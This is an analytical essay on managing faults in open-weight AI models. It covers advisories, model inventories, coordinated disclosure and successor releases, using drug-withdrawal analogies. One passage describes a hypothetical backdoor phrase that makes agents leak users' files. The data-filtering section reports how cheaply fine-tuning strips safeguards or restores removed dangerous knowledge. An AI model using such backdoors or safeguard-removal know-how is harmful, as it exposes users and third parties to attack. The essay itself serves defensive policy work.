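Makers of derivatives also need a way to state whether a numbered fault affects their models. The CVE programme began testing something similar for software in April 2026. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) explains that a product may contain a faulty component without being affected in the same way, so the pilot explores how suppliers further down the chain can add that information to the CVE record. The maker of LarkCode-9B could use such a system to publish its clean test result. Software suppliers can already issue machine-readable advisories in the CSAF format and use the VEX format to state whether a product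 is affected. The CVE Program's *CVE Technical Workshop Meeting Notes 2025* (2025) list adoption of both formats among the workshop's main topics, so even software suppliers have yet to adopt them fully.

An identifier is useful only to an organisation that knows which models it runs. Many companies keep a "bill of materials", a list of the components in each software product. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can also list AI models. A hospital with such an inventory could search it for Larkfield's hash and find every affected server within minutes. Without one, someone would have to ask each department, and the department that installed WardNotes-9B might not know that it came from Larkfield.

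At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat described how inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in one component of ordinary software with the products that contain it. Olandt suggested recording the original source of each component as a package URL, a standard address that a computer can look up. Hugging Face models can have these addresses too. An inventory that recorded the addresses of both WardNotes-9B and its parent would let an organisation match the advisory to the derivative even if nobody had updated the derivative's card. Nobody seems to have published how many organisations that run open models keep inventories this detailed.

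### Inference providers and application builders

An inference provider can warn people much more easily than the developer can. It has an account for every customer, knows which models each one has used, and can send an email or attach a notice to each reply. It could also convert the decimal commas itself, so that customers needn't do anything. The difficulty is getting the provider to act. A drug wholesaler gets a formal recall notice from the manufacturer, but the developer of an open model may not know which providers offer it, and no general rule seems to require providers to pass on an advisory. Resellers that switch between providers add another step at which the advisory may not be passed on.

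Application builders are the last link in the distribution chain before the public. A notice about Larkfield-9B would mean little to users of the charity's health chatbot, just as the name "Distaval" meant little to women who had unlabelled thalidomide at home. The charity therefore has to reword the notice for them, for example as "If you asked about a dose in the past three months, check the answer with a pharmacist." Sending this takes some courage because it invites complaints.

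Regulators have begun to ask for this kind of communication, though mostly from developers. The EU Code of Practice encourages developers to tell downstream users about risks, as Özcan and colleagues note. Tse and colleagues describe guidance from TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, that model providers and open-source communities should inform people of the risks and security responsibilities that come with a downloaded model. Neither measure ensures that the charity's users are told anything, whereas drug regulators can require a leaflet in every packet.

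### What an advisory tells attackers

An advisory that helps users avoid a flaw may also help attackers exploit it. Security researchers deal with this through coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the supplier, who prepares a patch. They agree on a deadline for publishing the details, often around 90 days. Attackers then learn about the flaw too, but by that time users can install the patch, and much modern software installs it automatically.

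The arrangement is already under strain because AI tools find so many flaws. Speakers at the CVE forum in July said that overloaded suppliers may struggle to check reports within the expected time, and that it may be unclear who is responsible for flaws found in abandoned projects. The more basic difficulty with open weights is that waiting for the patch makes sense only if the patch will close most of the holes, and a corrected model leaves the flaw in copies that people don't replace.

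A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the affected systems become safe after publication, and that publication multiplies attacks on each of the others by *k*. If all systems are equally valuable to attackers, publication reduces the total number of successful attacks only if

(1 − *p*) × *k* < 1.

For software that updates itself, *p* might be 0.9, so publishing an advisory is worthwhile unless it makes attacks on the remaining systems more than ten times as common. If only 30% of people running an open model act on an advisory, publishing it does more harm than good once attacks rise by about 43%.

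How far attacks would rise depends on the fault. The Larkfield defect is almost useless to an attacker, so *k* is close to 1 and the developer should publish everything at once. The same is true of most accidental faults. Speakers at the CVE forum also stressed that attackers exploit only a small fraction of the software flaws that become public, so it would be wrong to assume that every security-related fault has a large *k*.

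Publishing a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards in an advisory adds little to what someone with their own copy can do, since they can remove the safeguards altogether. But the same prompt may also work on a public chatbot that somebody else has built on the model, where the attacker can't change the weights. The most dangerous case is a hidden phrase that, when it appears on a web page, makes any agent built on the model send its user's files to a stranger. Publishing that phrase would let anyone attack thousands of systems whose owners hadn't read the advisory.

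The developer can split such an advisory into a public part and a private part. The public part names the affected files, describes the danger and gives a precaution that works without knowing the phrase, such as cutting the agent's access to private files. The developer sends the phrase itself privately to inference providers, hosting platforms and the largest known users, who can install filters that block it. This keeps *k* low while giving everyone else a way to protect themselves. Tse and colleagues point out that anyone with the weights can bypass such filters, but a company defending its own agent doesn't want to bypass them.

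While the phrase stays secret, small organisations can't test their own derivatives for it and have to take the warning partly on trust. The secret is also unlikely to last, because anyone can search the published weights for the same flaw, and many people may know the phrase after the private notices go out. If an attacker has a 10% chance of discovering it each year, the chance reaches 41% over five years (1 − 0.9⁵), and the old weights may well still be in use by then. The developer should therefore base the date for full publication on how long the main providers need to install their filters, and shouldn't wait until every old copy is gone.

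## Successor releases as a remedy

After FDA warnings, doctors changed their prescribing more readily when patients had another drug to switch to. An advisory about an open model should likewise be more effective if its readers have an alternative. The developer can provide one by publishing a corrected or safer successor. The old weights still work, so the successor has to attract users away from them.

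### Patches, safer versions and new generations

The smallest kind of successor is a patch, a corrected copy of the same model. Larkfield's developer might train Larkfield-9B a little further on prescriptions with decimal commas and publish the result as version 1.2. It would need the same hardware and otherwise behave almost identically, so switching would take users little effort. Some would switch without noticing, because software that fetches a model from Hugging Face normally takes the latest file at that address. Half of all downloads from the platform go to 200 models, according to Hugging Face (2026), so a patch to one of them could spread quickly this way. Users who request an exact version to guard against hijacked account names would not get the patch automatically.

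A safer version does the same jobs about as well as the old model but lacks some dangerous property. A school might choose an image model that can't produce nudity. A new generation is more capable overall, so people move to it even if they haven't heard of any fault in the old one. Llama 2 made the leaked LLaMA weights much less important in this way.

A company that hosts a closed model can make users leave it by shutting it down, even if the successor doesn't appeal to them. *When the Model Retires* (2026) describes how OpenAI scheduled GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and several other models for shutdown on 23 October 2026, after which every request to them would fail. A downloaded model keeps working after its successor is released.

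### Terfenadine and fexofenadine

Terfenadine, which went on sale in the United States in 1985 as Seldane, relieved hay fever without the drowsiness that older antihistamines caused. The liver normally converts nearly all of it into fexofenadine, which provides most of the relief. Some medicines, such as the antibiotic erythromycin, block that conversion, so terfenadine builds up in the blood and can fatally disturb the heart's rhythm. The FDA added a boxed warning in 1992 but left the drug on the market.

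In July 1996, the FDA approved fexofenadine as a drug in its own right. It relieved hay fever about as well as terfenadine and didn't have the same effect on the heart. Six months later, the agency proposed to withdraw terfenadine, on the grounds that patients could now get nearly all of its benefits without the danger. The manufacturer sold both drugs, so it lost little by the change, and it stopped selling terfenadine in early 1998.

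In the earlier comparison of a drug's benefits and harms, *b* stood for the serious events that a drug prevents and the best alternative doesn't. Fexofenadine reduced *b* for terfenadine almost to zero, so even a very rare heart problem was enough to justify withdrawal. A good successor to an open model would similarly strengthen the case for withdrawing the old one. Hosting platforms could remove the old weights without depriving anyone of much, and inference providers could move their customers to the new model. But when terfenadine's supply ended, even patients who would never have chosen to switch had to, whereas people who host their own models can keep using the old weights.

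### How quickly users move

Users of inference providers seem to switch models quickly, as they can often do so by changing a model's name in their software. According to OpenRouter data in *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), Meta's share of open-model traffic on the platform fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later. The data covered only the ten most-used open models each month, so some people were probably still using Llama. Most of the users who left went to other developers, mainly DeepSeek and Xiaomi, rather than to a newer Llama, so Meta could not have counted on its own successor to replace a faulty model.

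Derivatives change more slowly. Llama's share of new derivatives on Hugging Face peaked at 44% in August 2024 and was still 11% in February 2026, after a year in which Meta released few models. Lambert and Brand's running total of Llama downloads rose from 324 million in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026, so about a third of the downloads they had counted since late 2023 came in those six months. AI World counts more than 500 million downloads in 2025 for Llama 3.1 and 3.2 alone, both released in 2024. The two counts conflict unless they measure different things. Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from their earlier data, which may explain part of the gap. Many of these downloads will have been automatic, but they still show that software is using models from 2024.

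An analysis of Hugging Face by theCUBE Research also found that people keep using old models. It compared the 25 models with the most downloads in 2026 with the 25 that had the most likes, which people tend to give to new releases. Only one model was on both lists. The most downloaded were generally smaller, older models that companies had already built into their products.

The most direct evidence about replacement comes from Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*. They tracked the open models used in 323 software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and compared each release of a project with the next. Only 14% of these comparisons showed any change of model, while 38% showed a change in the ordinary software libraries that the projects relied on. The kinds of change differed even more:

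| Type of change | Models | Software libraries |
|---|---|---|
| Added | 88.6% | 37.6% |
| Removed | 8.3% | 23.1% |
| Replaced by a different one | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Updated to a newer version | Not counted separately | 38.9% |

Programmers routinely update libraries, but they tend to add a new model and keep the old one. The model they added most often was a version of BERT, which Google released in 2018. Banyongrakkul and colleagues found 328 changes with a stated reason, of which only four concerned poor or inconsistent output from a model. The projects they studied aren't typical of hospitals or businesses, since many are toolkits that deliberately support lots of models, and about a third of the explained changes were for testing. Even so, the figures suggest that adopting a successor is poor evidence that a project has dropped the old model.

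Nobody seems to have measured how many users of an open model install a patch to it, which is the figure a developer would most like to know. A platform could estimate this for automatic downloads by publishing separate download counts for each version of a file.

### Reasons to keep the old model

An organisation that has fine-tuned a model has usually paid for the examples, computing and staff time, and it can't recover that money by switching to a successor. If its fine-tuning is a small add-on file, that file was trained for the original weights and may work badly or not at all with the successor. Makers of derivatives have the same problem. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, with about 200 more appearing each day. Releasing a patched Qwen model would not correct these derivatives until somebody remade each one.

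The organisation must then test the new model, because a model with a better average score may still be worse for its own work. Suppose the old model gets 900 of 1,000 test questions right and the new one gets 920. The new model may have corrected 60 mistakes and introduced 40 others. A clinic that depended on some of those 40 answers would be worse off. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reports that the scores of two closed models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on a test of whether numbers are prime shifted by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions.

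Another reason for scientists to keep old weights is to repeat earlier experiments. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) found that the major companies had shut down every closed model used in 1,348 papers, so nobody could rerun those experiments through an official service. A researcher who has kept an open model's weights can still run it.

Hardware limits matter most when the successor is a new generation, because new generations are often larger. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Someone who runs one of these on a laptop can't move to a successor that needs five data-centre processors, however safe it is.

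The user bears these costs, while much of the benefit of switching may go to other people. Suppose that testing a patch would cost a recruitment firm $10,000, and that a fault in its current model costs the firm $2,000 a year in complaints and rejected applicants $50,000 a year in lost wages. If the firm expects to replace the model in three years anyway, leaving the fault alone saves it $4,000 and costs the applicants $150,000. A developer can reduce the testing bill by publishing exactly what a patch changes and how the patched model performs on the old model's tests, but making the firm liable for the applicants' losses would change its calculation much more.

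### OxyContin and the users who wanted the old version

OxyContin is a slow-release form of the opioid painkiller oxycodone. People who crushed the original tablets, then snorted or injected the powder, got many hours' worth of the drug at once. In August 2010, its maker, Purdue Pharma, stopped supplying those tablets and replaced them with ones that are hard to crush and turn to gel in water. Patients who swallowed their tablets whole had little reason to object. In 2013, the FDA said it would not approve generic copies of the original version.

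Theodore Cicero and colleagues (2012, *New England Journal of Medicine*) surveyed 2,566 people who were entering treatment for opioid dependence. The share who named OxyContin as their main drug fell from 36% before the change to 13% less than two years later. Of the 103 people the researchers questioned in more depth, about a quarter had found a way to defeat the new tablets' tamper resistance, and two thirds had switched to another opioid, most often heroin. A survey of people in treatment can't measure how many deaths followed.

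Two groups of economists tried to estimate that. Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula (2018) compared American states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before 2010. Heroin deaths then rose much more in states where misuse had been common, and they attributed a substantial share of the national rise to the new tablets. William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power (2019) looked for sudden breaks in the monthly trends and found that heroin deaths began to climb in September 2010, the month after the change. The deaths grew faster where heroin and opioids had been easier to get. They estimated that for each prescription opioid death the new tablets prevented, one more person died from heroin.

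Both studies assume that nothing else affected the same places at the same time. Wilson Compton and colleagues (2016) argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that cheaper, purer and more available heroin was a major cause of the increase, and that the increase had begun before 2010. Their argument makes the one-for-one estimate less certain, but it doesn't explain as easily why heroin deaths rose most where OxyContin misuse had been most common.

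Most users would accept a safer successor to an open model, as most pain patients accepted the new OxyContin tablets, but people who wanted the removed property would look for a way around the change. This would be easier for them than it was for OxyContin users, because Purdue's old tablets ran out and nobody could legally make more, while an old model stays available to anyone who has a copy. Misusers would therefore have less need to move to something more dangerous, but the successor would also do less to stop them.

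Law-abiding users may also want a property that a successor model removes. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users complained that they missed the older model's warmth, and within days the company gave paying customers access to it again. If GPT-4o had been an open model, those users could have kept using it without OpenAI's permission.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

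Developers usually make a model safer by training it to refuse certain requests, but this leaves the underlying knowledge in the weights, so someone with a copy can cheaply undo the refusals. With pretraining data filtering, the developer removes text on a dangerous subject before the model's initial training, so the model never learns about it. Developers can't apply this to an existing model, so a filtered successor has to be trained from scratch.

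In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the method on language models with 6.9 billion weights. They listed specialist terms from 24,453 biology documents that might be relevant to weapons, then removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. In a milder variant, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

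The researchers then measured the models' knowledge with a public multiple-choice test of harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On a harder format, in which the model couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. On other subjects, they did about as well as an unfiltered model.

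Filtering also resisted tampering much better than earlier safeguards, which typically fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, and the models still resisted. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles broke the comparison safeguards but didn't restore the filtered knowledge, so somebody who makes a derivative of a filtered model for an innocent purpose won't restore that knowledge by accident.

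The protection is cheap to attack in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of reversing it at under $100. The greater obstacle is finding suitable text. The public test and its accompanying datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble, but only one group has to do it, as with stripping out safeguards.

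Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. The filtered models answered questions about a relevant abstract well when O'Brien and colleagues included it in the prompt. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of the subject, blocked this, but no defence they tried withstood abstracts combined with fine-tuning. Their models were also text-only and less capable than others of their size, and GLM-5.3 has more than 100 times as many weights.

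Later work has supported the first half of the finding more than the second. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested filtering on medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, in models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. It filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. The largest model had about as much medical knowledge as an unfiltered one trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power, and the effect was greater in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict how proteins behave, and also found that filtering worked better in larger models. Yet fine-tuning restored the lost performance for $80 or less, even in their largest model, which had 3 billion weights.

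That cost rose faster than the model's size. The largest model had 20 times as many weights as one of the smaller ones, but restoring its performance took roughly 30 to 80 times as much computing. If the cost rose only in proportion to size, it would be $12,000 to $20,000 for a model as large as GLM-5.3, so the observed pattern suggests a higher cost, perhaps several times higher. This is a very rough guess, since protein models and chatbots learn different things. Even the lower estimate would deter a curious teenager, but a well-funded group could probably afford the higher one.

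None of these studies repeated the *Deep Ignorance* experiment exactly, and Casper and colleagues cite a test in which one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. They conclude that filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for simpler tendencies, such as toxic language, or for very narrow topics. It is unclear whether filtering could remove a model's ability to attack computers but keep its ability to defend them, since both draw on much the same knowledge. A developer could instead confine the dangerous ability to a removable module, as described earlier. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports that this closely matched the results of filtering in models with up to 5 billion weights.

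Developers don't necessarily filter out the most dangerous subjects. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from November 2026, says that the developers removed personal data and sexual content but left filters for individual harms to future work.

### Why a misuser would switch

Somebody who wants the knowledge that filtering removes has no reason to switch from an unfiltered model to an equally capable filtered one. A filtered successor could reduce this kind of misuse only among newcomers who never find the old weights.

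The case for filtering is stronger when the successor is a new generation. Someone who wants both the new model's greater ability and the missing knowledge must pay to restore that knowledge or supply it in the prompt. They could get it from the old model and pass it to the new one, much as O'Brien and colleagues did with abstracts, but this takes effort, and the old model may get important details wrong. Filtering can therefore keep a new release from making matters much worse, though it does nothing about the weights already in circulation.

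### Adding to what can't be taken back

A successor can also leave the world more dangerous than it was. Let *M* be the ability of the best open model in some dangerous field, and *C* the ability of the successor. After the release, the best available is

max(*M*, *C*).

A successor release can increase the capabilities available to the public but can't reduce them, because the old weights remain available. If somebody had found a serious fault in GLM-5.2's medical advice, Z.ai could have told users to move to GLM-5.3. Those users would have had better medical advice, but the release would also have given the public a model that could build working exploits.

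Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on rare events as well as common ones. Suppose the old model's fault injures 100 people a year, and 60% of that harm stops when a successor appears. If the successor's extra ability creates a 1% chance each year of an attack that injures 10,000 people, the successor adds 100 expected injuries a year and prevents 60. A patch would prevent many of the same injuries without adding the new ability. Developers should therefore correct accidental faults with patches where they can, even if they have a better model ready, although this means they must keep maintaining models that no longer bring them much attention.

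Small increases in risk can compound when developers defend each successor as only slightly more dangerous than open models that people can already download, because each release becomes the baseline for the next. If each release adds 5% to the risk from the best existing model, the risk after 15 releases is 1.05¹⁵, or about 2.1, times the original. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each release with the models available on a fixed date.

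Refusing to release a successor may not gain much time either. In *The Open-Weight Problem*, Kim (2026) puts the gap between open and closed models at about three months, while Casper and colleagues cite six to twelve. If a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, one developer's restraint delays the danger by months at most. Those months can still help defenders, as the two-week delay before GLM-5.3's release did, and the delay would be longer if several developers each waited for the others to release first.

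### Where replacement helps most

A successor does most good when the people who choose the model also want the fault gone:

| Harm | Reason to switch | Most suitable successor |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital's model misreads doses | Strong, since the hospital is liable | Patch |
| A recruiter's model ranks applicants unfairly | Weak, unless the law or customers insist | Patch |
| A companion chatbot flatters its users | Mixed, since some users like it | Safer version |
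| Someone uses a model to write malware | None | No successor removes the old model |

In the earlier example of Models A and B, withdrawing Model A, whose harm was mostly accidental, left about 68% of that model's harm if half of the prevented harm came back as people moved to other faulty models. If a sound successor attracted most of those people, so that only a tenth of the prevented harm came back, about 42% would remain. For Model B, whose harm was mostly deliberate, the same successor would reduce the remaining harm only from 90% to 82%. The 42% and 82% figures assume that the successor creates no new harm, which is reasonable for a patch but much less so for a new generation.
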